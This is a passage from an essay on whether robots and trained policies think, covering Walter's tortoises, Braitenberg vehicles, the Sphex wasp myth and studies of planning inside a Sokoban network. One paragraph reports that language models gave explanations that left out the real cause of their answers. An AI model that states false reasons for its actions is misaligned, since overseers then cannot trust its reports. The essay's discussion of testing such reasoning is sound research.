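W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small robots that, unlike walking machines, looked as though they wanted particular things. He called them tortoises, named them Elmer and Elsie, and showed them to the press in 1949. He described them in *Scientific American* in 1950, and in 1951 published an article on a circuit that allowed a tortoise to learn. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Owen Holland, 2003) reconstructs how they worked from Walter's operating notes and from photographs of their paths.

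Walter wanted to know whether complicated behaviour depends less on the number of a brain's units than on how those units are connected. He therefore gave each tortoise only two amplifying valves, which he compared to two nerve cells. The valves controlled two relays (electrical switches), which controlled a driving motor and a steering motor. A light sensor turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing. The shell hung loosely on a rubber mount and closed an electrical contact if anything pushed it aside.

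| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | What it looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No light in view | Half speed | Full speed | Exploring in loops |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Hurrying towards the light |
| Very bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Shying away |
| Shell touches something | The relays switch back and forth about once a second | The same | Butting, turning and recoiling |

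A moderate light affected the relays only after both valves had amplified the signal, but a very bright light needed amplification by only one. Since a lamp appears four times as bright from half the distance, a tortoise could head towards one and then veer away as it got close.

The tortoise rarely went straight to the light. When the light came into view, the steering stopped at whatever angle it was at, so the tortoise usually drifted off course until the sensor lost the light. Then the steering started again, the sensor came round, and the tortoise set off on a slightly better heading. Walter recognised this as negative feedback, the principle that Rosenblueth and colleagues had found in the homing torpedo.

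When the tortoise's shell touched an obstacle, the contact connected the output of the second valve to the input of the first. The amplifier became an oscillator and could no longer respond to light, so until the tortoise was free, it ignored even a lamp that would normally attract it. If the obstacles were light enough to move, the tortoise pushed them about and sometimes left them in a neat row against the wall. Walter remarked that this "tidy behaviour looks very sensible", but he attributed it to simple reflexes interacting.

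The tortoises' apparent hunger came from a weakness in the circuit, whose valves amplified less as the battery ran down. Walter put a 20-watt lamp in a hutch with a charger. A freshly charged tortoise found the lamp too bright and stayed out, but a run-down tortoise no longer reacted to the brightness and went in. The charger held it there until the battery was full, when the lamp would drive it out again. The tortoise had no separate hunger mechanism and no record of where the hutch was.

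Holland found no record of this cycle ever working completely. Walter thought that most tortoises, left alone, would run out of power before they got home. The lamp eventually set the original hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to its replacement. In a photograph that seems to show Elsie responding to herself in a mirror, she was probably heading for the reflection of a candle and then bumping into the glass. She was carrying the candle so that the camera could record her path.

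Walter's captions are therefore evidence about people as well as robots, because he described the tortoise's behaviour as free will and self-recognition even though he had designed its circuit. He sometimes qualified these words. For example, he used "free will" to mean unpredictability, and said that a tortoise placed between two equal lamps could choose one even though its mechanism was deterministic. Its rotating sensor found one lamp before the other.

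### Crossing two wires

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg took this kind of design further in his book *Vehicles* (1984), a series of thought experiments about small machines. One has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. Each sensor controls the motor on its own side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster the motor turns.

For example, if there is a lamp ahead and to the left, the left wheel might turn at 6 centimetres per second and the right at 4. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, the vehicle turns at

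(6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2 radians per second

which is about 11 degrees per second, to the right. It swings away from the lamp and slows down as the light gets weaker. Braitenberg describes this vehicle as a coward that dislikes the source.

Suppose someone crosses the wires, so that the left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left. With the lamp in the same place, the right wheel turns at 6 and the left at 4. The vehicle turns at the same rate as before, but to the left. As it approaches the lamp, both sensors receive more light, so it speeds up until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg calls this vehicle aggressive.

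Both vehicles have the same parts and respond to the same light, but an observer who saw only their movements might attribute different temperaments to them. Braitenberg thought this kind of mistake was common. It is easy to invent a machine that behaves in a certain way but much harder to work out a machine's mechanism from its behaviour, and he thought people who try tend to overestimate how complicated the mechanism is.

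Braitenberg's example is very good evidence that observers can mistake a difference in wiring for a difference in character. It is weaker evidence about fear and aggression themselves. If a neuroscientist found that a frightened animal and an attacking one differed at a single crossing of nerves, we would know how the animal's brain selects between the two. The animal might still feel something, because the rest of its brain might do much that Braitenberg's vehicle has no parts for.

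### The ant on the beach

Some of the complexity in a creature's path may come from its surroundings. Herbert Simon made this point in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) with the example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path winds and doubles back, and a drawing of it would look complicated. But the ant is only dealing with each pebble and small dune as it gets there, so the complexity of the path comes largely from the beach.

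An animal could follow a rule with two parts: walk towards the nest, and if something is in the way, turn left until the way is clear. The same rule would produce a straight line on smooth sand and dozens of turns on a pebbly beach, and the turns would differ from one beach to another. Similarly, many of the delivery robots' pauses on the Spanish campus came from the students around them, so robots running the same software in an empty hall would look much less considerate.

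Simon's ant is probably the best analogy for a defender of the rolling-ball argument, since its path, like the ball's, reflects the ground. But unlike the ball, the ant has a general sense of where home is. The beach explains why the ant turned left at a particular pebble, but to explain why it is closer to the nest after forty such turns, we have to mention something about the ant.

Simon proposed that human beings, like ants, are quite simple when considered as behaving systems, and that the complexity of our behaviour largely reflects our surroundings. To make this plausible, he counted much of what we remember as part of the environment in which we think. He was describing how people think, and didn't conclude that they have no thoughts. Anyone who uses the ant to show that robots have no thoughts therefore needs to explain why the same argument wouldn't apply to people.

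### Triangles with motives

A good deal of the apparent thought also comes from observers. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed students a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked one group of 34 students to write down what had happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people.

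A second group, of 36, answered ten questions, including "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" and "Why did the two triangles fight?" The web page *heider and simmel* reprints the questions. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a page for a psychology course, 97 per cent called the large triangle aggressive or a bully. Forty-seven per cent described the small triangle with words such as "brave", and 36 per cent with words such as "sly". Seventy-five per cent saw the disc as timid or frightened, and 61 per cent explicitly described it as female.

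The first group's answers are better evidence than these percentages that viewers see motives without prompting, because the questions behind the percentages described the shapes as people and mentioned that two of them had fought. The students were still partly right, since there was a plan behind the fight, but it belonged to whoever arranged the shapes' movements rather than to the triangle.

A robot can seem thoughtful even to people who know exactly how it works. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes Kismet, a robot head from his laboratory at MIT with an expressive face and a variable for loneliness. When the loneliness value was high, Kismet's vision program gave more weight to skin colour than to the bright colours of toys, so its eyes were more likely to turn to a human face. The students who had programmed Kismet knew all this, but they usually found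 it unsettling when someone restarted its vision system and its eyes moved mechanically right, left, up and down to recalibrate.

Sherry Turkle, a critic of the claims of artificial intelligence research, had a similar experience with Cog, a humanoid robot in the same laboratory. It turned its head to follow her, and she found herself competing with another visitor for its attention. Jim Lynch, an engineer who had designed the electronics of a robotic doll, heard it crying for its bottle and went to find one before he realised what he was doing, even though he could have switched the doll off.

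These anecdotes come from the man who ran the laboratory and co-founded the company that made the doll, so they don't show how common such reactions are. But Lynch knew how the doll worked and still went for the bottle, which complicates Minsky's remark that Builder looks like the ball once we know how it works. This doesn't mean Lynch believed the doll was hungry, since people can react to something as if it had feelings while being sure that it doesn't.

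### From some machines to all machines

How much an impression of thought should count depends on how often we would have it anyway:

new odds that it thinks = old odds × P(looks thoughtful | thinks) / P(looks thoughtful | doesn't think)

Suppose that 90 per cent of thinking systems and 60 per cent of unthinking ones would look thoughtful to us. Looking thoughtful would then multiply the odds that a system thinks by only 1.5, raising a 10 per cent probability to about 14 per cent. Nobody knows the true percentages, but the tortoises and the triangles suggest that a high proportion of unthinking systems would look thoughtful, at least for simple movements such as chasing, fleeing and hesitating.

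But the second percentage depends on what the machine does. A tortoise can edge round an obstacle and then find a lamp that comes back into view. It could turn away from the lamp, go down another corridor and approach from the far side only by luck, because its circuit doesn't record where the lamp was once the light is out of sight. The delivery robot at the blocked junction could take such a route because its map showed a destination that its sensors couldn't detect, and two valves and a light sensor wouldn't explain that ability. The more kinds of obstruction a machine can cope with, the fewer simple designs could account for its success.

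Finding that some thoughtful-looking machines are simple inside also doesn't show that all of them are. Walter and Braitenberg set out to get as much as they could from as few parts as possible, so their machines show what simple designs can do but aren't a fair sample of machines in general. We know that a tortoise has no map because we can inspect its circuit, and the same kind of inspection finds a map and a search procedure in the delivery robot.

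A defender may answer that the map and the search are also part of a fixed design, and that being fixed is what rules out thought. The walkers and tortoises don't support this any better than the ball does, because nearly all of them are simple as well as fixed. One exception is the MIT walker, among the robots that Collins and colleagues built, whose policy wasn't fixed. It made small random changes to 35 numbers in its controller, measured how each change affected its walking, and learned to walk in about ten minutes. Yet few people would say that it thought about walking. Removing the fixed policy from such a simple machine doesn't seem to produce thought, and the machine's simplicity may be enough to explain why. These examples therefore can't show whether a far richer machine could think while following a fixed design.

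## Does a robot that learns still do only what its designers put in?

The MIT walker learned from its own stumbling, but its engineers chose the 35 numbers it could change and the rule for changing them. A defender of the rolling-ball argument can therefore say that learning makes no difference, because a robot learns only what its makers set it up to learn. People made a version of this argument before anyone had built a programmable computer.

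### From Lovelace to Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In the same notes she suggested that it might compose elaborate music, if a person first worked out the relations between musical sounds and expressed them in a form it could work on.

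Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) answers a version of Ada Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumes that someone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every line of a chess program without knowing what its fortieth move will be.

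Turing's stronger reply comes at the end of the paper, where he proposes building a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. He argued that a machine with fixed rules can still learn, because the rules that learning changes are temporary and more modest in scope. He suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can be passed and repealed under it.

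By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a draughts program that could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to play better than he did. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied the list of features, and the program adjusted the weights as it played.

A simplified version might use only two features:

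score = w₁ × (lead in pieces) + w₂ × (lead in available moves)

Suppose one move would leave Samuel's program a piece ahead but with two fewer available moves than its opponent, and another would leave it level on pieces with three more available moves. If the formula gives each extra piece a weight of 4 and each extra move a weight of 1, the positions score 2 and 3, so the program gives up the piece. If it loses enough games this way and the weight for pieces rises to 6, the positions score 4 and 3, and it keeps the piece. Samuel would have written the formula and the method for adjusting the weights, but he wouldn't have told the program to keep the piece.

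Norbert Wiener, who co-wrote the 1943 paper about purpose, used Samuel's program as an example in a 1960 article in *Science*. He argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them dangerous as well as useful, because people may react too slowly to stop them. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that year. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it produces only what someone put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

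Samuel's claim depends on what "put in" means. If it covers everything that follows from what the programmer supplied, he may well be right, but the claim hardly limits what a machine can do. In that sense, Euclid put every theorem of his geometry into his axioms, including those that nobody has proved yet. If it means that a person had the result in mind, Samuel's own program is a counterexample, because it learned to play draughts better than he could.

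### Putnam's phonograph record

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, discussed a similar claim, which he called the phonograph-record argument. In this argument, a robot "plays" behaviour as a record plays music, so when we laugh at a robot's joke, we are really appreciating the programmer's wit.

Putnam, a philosopher of mind, accepted that some robots would do only what their designers put in. If a robot's brain were only a library of routines, each of which the programmer had imagined in full detail, the robot would be uninteresting and could never learn anything the programmer didn't know. But he also imagines a robot that starts out as helpless as a newborn baby and picks up our culture by growing up among people. If it later invents a joke, the programmer may never have heard it, having invented only a system that could produce new jokes. The programmer also might not be able to predict what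 the robot will do, just as a psychologist who knew all the laws of human psychology might not be able to predict what people do in everyday life.

This is a good reply to the claim that the wit is the programmer's, but it doesn't show that the wit is the robot's. It might be nobody's, just as a cloud that looks like the prime minister can be funny although no one has made a joke. Putnam didn't claim to have shown more than this. He stipulated that his robot obeys the same psychological laws as a human being, and he found the usual arguments *for* robot consciousness almost nonexistent.

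Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), traced part of the objection to the way most people wrote programs. In languages like BASIC, programmers had to imagine every step in advance, so it was hard for them to see how a program could do anything they hadn't thought of. He pointed out that their difficulty in imagining this didn't make it impossible for the machine. In the General Problem Solver, by contrast, programmers wrote rules that applied whenever their conditions held. They could tell the program what kinds of thing to try without knowing which would work, so it could solve problems the programmers couldn't. An earlier program by the same researchers had found some rather novel proofs in logic.

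Anyone can solve a problem by trying things at random for long enough, and Minsky agreed that this wouldn't be intelligent. But the General Problem Solver also used advice about which situations were better than others. Minsky compared its search to climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upwards. He admitted that this method has a serious weakness, because the climber may get stuck on a small peak and never reach the summit. A ball rolling downhill through syrup can get stuck in a small dip in the same way. Minsky thought people share this weakness and are nearly always stuck on small peaks themselves.

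He thought it made no sense to say that programs that remember a great deal of their past do only what they are told, since their programmers know so little about what the programs will meet or remember. But a programmer can also be ignorant of what a thoughtless machine will do. To answer the objection properly, we need to know what learning puts into a machine.

### How engineers make a robot policy

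In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a robot policy made from a language model that also takes in images. Google trained the model to produce robot movements directly, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. The company called it a vision-language-action model, and the approach became standard in the industry. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot training data. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, said the model had to connect what it had learned about her from the internet to the right movement.

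*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides the development of such policies into stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns general patterns from a large dataset. In supervised post-training, it learns to perform tasks, typically by copying recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning improves it further. Some policies keep learning after people start using them.

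The copying stage uses a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the policy matches the demonstrations. A common form is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ, cᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, of which RT-2 had billions. The recordings contain N moments. At moment i, the robot's sensor reading was oᵢ, the command to the robot was cᵢ, and the person demonstrating the task chose the action aᵢ. The term π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ, cᵢ) is the probability the policy gives that action. If the person turned left and the policy gave turning left a probability of 0.2, that moment adds 1.61 to the sum, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 0.8, that moment adds only 0.22.

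If the demonstrators slow down whenever someone walks past, a policy can get a low loss only by giving slow movements a high probability in those moments. The engineers can therefore end up with a considerate-looking robot without writing any rule about consideration, even though the loss formula has no term for people or politeness.

| Part of the robot | What designers fix | What training fills in |
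| --- | --- | --- |
| Body | Motors, joints, cameras and other sensors | How to use them together |
| Network | Its size and the layout of its connections | The value of each parameter |
| Data | Which recordings to collect and which to leave out | Patterns that run through them |
| Objective | The loss or reward | Behaviour that does well by it |
| Limits | Top speed, forbidden areas, emergency stops | What to do within them |

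Designers choose the procedure that fills in the right-hand column, so they do cause what ends up there. A defender of the rolling-ball argument will say that they therefore fix that column too. But Google's engineers couldn't have looked up in their plans how the robot would get a can of Coca-Cola to Taylor Swift, whereas the delivery robot's engineers could look up its five-second wait.

### Where a ball really does roll downhill

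Training itself resembles a ball on a slope. Suppose a very simple policy steers a robot away from people by turning θ degrees for each unit of closeness. In two recordings, a human driver turned 10 degrees when a person's closeness was 1 and 20 degrees when it was 2. If we measure the loss by the average squared error, which is often used when actions are quantities like angles, then

L(θ) = ½[(θ − 10)² + (2θ − 20)²] = 2.5(θ − 10)²

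On a graph, this is a valley with its lowest point at θ = 10. To get there, the training program repeatedly works out the slope of the valley at the current value of θ and takes a step downhill:

new θ = θ − 0.1 × dL/dθ = θ − 0.5(θ − 10)

If θ starts at 0, it moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and the loss falls from 250 to 62.5, then to about 16 and 4. The rule is nearly the same as the equation for the ball in syrup, with the loss in place of height and small steps in place of continuous motion. On a more complicated surface, it can get stuck in the same way. (Real training programs usually estimate the slope from a random sample of the data and often add something like momentum, so they sometimes go uphill.)

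However, training moves the parameter down this valley, not the robot. Once training stops, θ stays near 10, and when the robot turns away from people in a corridor, it isn't descending the error surface or any physical slope. A network with billions of parameters has an error surface with billions of dimensions, and descending it could produce a simple reflex or a procedure that compares several routes before choosing one. We can't tell which it produced just from knowing that training descended an error surface.

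### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a neural network that had learned the game from 250 million moves. Unlike the delivery robot, whose engineers wrote its route search, this network had *model-free* training, which means that nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through future moves.

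Bush and colleagues said the network would count as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. The network's memory is laid out like the board, and each of its three layers has 32 numbers for each square. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of those 32 numbers, to predict which way the player would next push a box off a square, if at all. Another probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a square.

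The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network itself must have computed much of the prediction. Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles the arrows first marked a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. If the player had to stand still for the first five turns, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

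Bush and colleagues then altered the routes to test whether they influenced the player's moves or were only a by-product. They made 200 puzzles in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The player normally took the short one. In the network's memory, they added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the player solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of about the same size.

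| Layer altered | Player's path: plan patterns | Player's path: random patterns | Box's route: plan patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the player's path are hard to explain unless the network was using these patterns to decide where to go. The first-layer result for boxes is less impressive, and the random controls varied a lot between sets of patterns.

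In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the procedure in another network of the same type. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and they identified 59 that store routes. High values in a "right" channel mean that a box or the player will move right from those squares. The network starts routes at the boxes and at the targets and extends them one square at a time until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that a different route can take over. When the researchers stopped the 59 channels from carrying information between turns, the rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37.

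Earlier work also found that this kind of network often pauses for a few turns before it starts to move, and that its plan changes faster during the pause. An engineer decided how long the delivery robot should wait at the junction, but this pause came from training, and the network seems to use it.

Both teams describe a state inside the machine that represents future moves and determines what it does next. That state fits the definition of an internal model, and the designers didn't write it. The network also made new plans when the researchers added and removed walls, even though its parameters were fixed. This matters for the formal tests that trained policies tend to fail. But the evidence comes from a tiny world with simple rules. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary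 environment.

A critic might say that a player whose plans we can rewrite from outside is only a puppet. Putnam considered a similar argument, that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it at any time. He replied that surgeons might one day be able to reprogram a criminal by operating on his brain. If the man could still learn and develop afterwards, Putnam saw no reason to think him less human.

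### Robots with a reward for curiosity

A network that plays one game thousands of times could still be a little like Putnam's phonograph if it replayed what had worked before. A better test is to give a robot instructions it has never had. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) did this with simulated robots. Each robot had two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. The commands combined six verbs, six colours and five objects, as in "push left magenta cone". The researchers used 60 of the 180 possible commands in training and kept the other 120 for testing.

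Herald Business, reporting the study's publication in *Science Advances* in 2026, wrote that a reward for curiosity raised the robots' success rate from 41 to 85.1 per cent. The paper gives both figures as success rates on the 120 commands not used in training, after 60,000 rounds of training. But when Tinker and colleagues trained the robots without curiosity for twice as long, the robots' success rate reached 80.8 per cent. They concluded that curiosity speeds up this kind of learning but isn't strictly necessary for it.

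The robots learned to choose movements that increased the sum of three terms:

curiosity + reward for carrying out the command + randomness of movement

The curiosity term measures how much a new observation changes the network's estimate of what is going on. Suppose, in a simplified case, that a robot gives even odds to a pole being loose or fixed, and after pushing it is 90 per cent sure that it's loose. The curiosity term is then

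0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the robot was already 90 per cent sure and the push doesn't change this, the term is zero, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the experiment. Partway through training, the robots often behaved as if they were playing and didn't follow the commands. By the end, they carried out the commands quickly and accurately.

The 120 test commands were new only in a limited sense. The robots had heard every word in them, and may have heard some of the combinations as descriptions, because in training a voice also named any goal that a robot happened to achieve. With a smaller vocabulary that allowed only 48 commands, success on the untrained ones dropped to 29 per cent. Still, the robots usually responded correctly to the 120 test commands, which nobody had given them before, and they could not have done that by playing back a recording.

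Tinker and colleagues also let a robot see its surroundings only at the first step of a task, then replaced the camera images with the robot's own predictions. A fully trained robot, told to touch the top of a yellow pillar, predicted the scene well enough to do it. The same robot halfway through training wandered and predicted an object that wasn't there. In this experiment, the robot's internal model guided its movements almost alone, whether or not the model was accurate.

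### Robots that write out their reasoning

Some recent robots look much more as if they are thinking, because they produce sentences about what they are going to do. Google DeepMind (2025) described its model Gemini Robotics 1.5 as one that "thinks before taking action and shows its process". On a product page, the company also claims that this improves the robot's actions and makes its decisions more transparent.

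Many humanoid robots divide the work between two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). One makes a high-level plan, and the other turns it into motor commands. In the version Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July, the planning model observes the room, works out the steps and tracks progress. Parada (2026) introduced the next version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. It divides the work in the same way, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which also reports that a humanoid robot running it tied a bow and that others assembled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96 per cent success rate.

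These are the developer's own results, and a high success rate doesn't show whether the sentences contributed to it. In the two-model design, the plan is an input to the model that moves the arm, so a different plan can lead to different movements. But the second model also receives the camera images and might make the same movements whatever the plan is. When a single model writes its reasoning and then acts, the link is less certain, because something earlier in the network could produce both the sentence and the movement. Language models have already given reasons that weren't their real ones. In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

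The Sokoban experiments suggest a way to test whether a robot's reasoning causes its actions. An engineer could change "pick up the red cup" to "pick up the blue cup" in the robot's reasoning, leave everything else the same, and see which cup it picks up. If it still picks up the red one, the sentence described the action but didn't cause it. The robot might still be planning, as the Sokoban player does without producing words, but we would need to look for the plan elsewhere.

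### Surprise and the choice of objective

A defender of the rolling-ball argument can accept all these results and say they show only that trained machines are hard to predict. A ball on rough ground is also hard to predict, and nobody thinks it is cleverer than a ball on a smooth slope. This seems to me a fair reply to Turing's remark that machines surprised him, and to much of what Minsky says about programmers who can't foresee what their programs will do.

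The ball comparison is much weaker against the Sokoban experiments, which don't depend on surprise. Bush and colleagues found a plan by showing that they could predict the player's moves, and then change those moves by changing the plan. We can better predict a ball's path over rough ground by learning more about the ground, but the ball contains no record of its future route that we could edit to send it another way.

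The sceptic's other reply is that a designer still chose the objective. Tinker and colleagues included curiosity in theirs, so their robots explored by design. But an objective doesn't fully determine what a robot learns. In another experiment, they swapped the meanings of two commands, so that a robot had to go near the green pole when told to watch the magenta pillar, and vice versa. Ten robots trained with the same objective for the same length of time had success rates on the swapped commands ranging from 5 to 90 per cent, so the objective can't explain the difference between them.

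Samuel could still say that the Sokoban player's intention to push a box left is subsidiary, derived from an aim its trainers chose. That may be true, and whether an aim someone else supplied can ever be a machine's own is a separate question. But the trainers supplied the aim of solving puzzles and knew nothing about this box. The network worked out that the box should go left, sometimes after trying a shorter route and dropping it because a wall was in the way.

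## Is a robot's programming like an animal's instinct?

Animals also do things that look thoughtful without being taught. A spider that has never seen a web can spin one. An *instinct* is a behaviour of this kind, which natural selection has shaped and the animal does not have to learn, though some scientists doubt that the concept is sound. If instincts are mindless and a robot's program is like an instinct, then an insect is a much better example for the rolling-ball argument than a ball, because an insect has senses and a brain. For fifty years, many cognitive scientists thought that a wasp provided such an example.

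### The wasp and the cricket

In *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), the engineer Dean Wooldridge described how a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* provides food for her young. She digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and brings it back. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside as if to see that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she carries it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. Wooldridge wrote that this happened forty times in one case.

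The first check looks prudent. By the fortieth, the wasp has just been inside thirty-nine times, and it is hard to believe that she knows what the check is for. Wooldridge compared her routine to a set of subroutines in a computer's memory, which certain inputs call into play. Three rules would be enough to produce it:

1. On reaching the entrance with a cricket, put it down and go in.
2. On coming out, if the cricket is at the entrance, drag it in.
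3. On coming out, if the cricket is somewhere else, carry it to the entrance.

The third rule leads back to the first, so the wasp repeats the loop as long as someone keeps moving the cricket. Nothing in the rules records that the wasp has already looked inside.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that only seems intelligent. Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years, partly to express the fear that people are sphexish too, though less obviously. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) lists many other writers who accepted the story as fact, including one who compared the wasp to a calculator adding ten and ten.

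### What the wasps actually did

Keijzer traced Wooldridge's version to *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. They named the experimenter, the French naturalist Henri Fabre, and added in the same paragraph that an American wasp had eventually dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out both details.

Fabre published his experiment in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times before he lost patience, and the other wasps he tried in that colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony, some distance away, a wasp of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours soon did the same. The next day, wasps in another place were fooled every time. Fabre concluded that the clever wasps were a minority but didn't explain how he knew. Unchanging instincts fitted his belief that God had created each species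 together with its behaviour.

The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, Darwinians who expected behaviour to vary, tried the experiment on a *Sphex* that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, she carried her prey back to the entrance four times and took it straight in the fifth time. On the last day, she went inside seven times before she changed her routine. They tested only one wasp, but her behaviour shows that the loop can end.

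Keijzer also describes later trials by G. P. Baerends, Walter Teschner, Ribi and Ribi, and Jane Brockmann. Several of their wasps hunted caterpillars rather than crickets.

| Observer | Wasp | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then took the prey in |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repeats |
| Teschner (1959) | One *Podalonia* wasp | 15 repeats, then grabbed the prey before he could move it |
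| Ribi and Ribi (1979) | *Sphex cognatus* | Several repeats, then went straight in |
| Brockmann (1985) | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 stopped for other reasons |

Brockmann's results are the most informative, because she tested many wasps and put the prey in 15 different places in random order. They support Keijzer's conclusion that endless repetition isn't the rule. But of the 22 wasps that either broke the loop or went on to the end, 12 never broke it, so prolonged repetition is common. When she retested 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five got out.

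Going back inside may also be less foolish than it looks. Brockmann thought that it protects against prey getting stuck, which easily happens when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round in the burrow so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. For them, the visit is part of how they move and perhaps not a check. We don't usually call a pilot stupid for restarting a checklist after an interruption, though the pilot is also following a fixed rule.

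On the other hand, a wasp that breaks the loop isn't necessarily thinking. If she had a counter like the one that limits the delivery robot's retries, she would stop after a set number of repeats and seem to have seen through the trick. A counter doesn't explain as well what Teschner's wasp number 91 did. Her nest was on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. The seventh time, she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned. A counter could have made her stop trying, but it wouldn't have given her a new grip. This is only one observation, though.

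Keijzer offers two hypotheses about why the story lasted. The first is that it suited people who disagreed about minds, so neither side had much reason to check it. Fabre used it to separate instinct from reason, whereas Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human intelligence has a mechanical explanation too. The second hypothesis is that we stop seeing something as an agent when somebody controls it. Barrett and Johnson (2003) found that displays that usually seemed animate stopped seeming so when viewers could start them at will, and an experimenter who moves the cricket has similar control over the wasp. If this is right, a robot may look less like an agent to the person holding its remote control. But we can also make a friend turn round by calling her name, and this tells us little about whether she thinks.

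### A goose without an egg

A better-established example of rigid behaviour comes from Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, two founders of ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural conditions. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, puts the underside of her beak on the egg, and rolls it back. If Lorenz took the egg away while she was reaching for it, she still completed the movement.

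The University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition* describes the movement as a "hard-wired program" that runs to completion once triggered. In this, the goose is like a robot that rolls forward for forty seconds whatever is in front of it. But an egg doesn't roll straight, so while it is under her beak, she also moves her beak from side to side to keep it on course. According to the web page *Konrad Lorenz*, if the egg slips away, she returns to the nest, sees that it is still outside, and starts again. So she corrects the egg's path by feedback, much as a homing torpedo corrects its own, even though she can't stop the pull halfway. Lorenz's experiment shows that one part of her behaviour is rigid, but we would need other experiments to find out whether the rest is.

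Even a rigid sequence of actions can depend on memory. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* reports that tadpoles on a frog's back trigger a stereotyped sequence in which the frog travels to a pool, inspects it, drops off the tadpoles and goes home. To do this, the frog has to remember where the pools are.

### Honeybees and a glass wall

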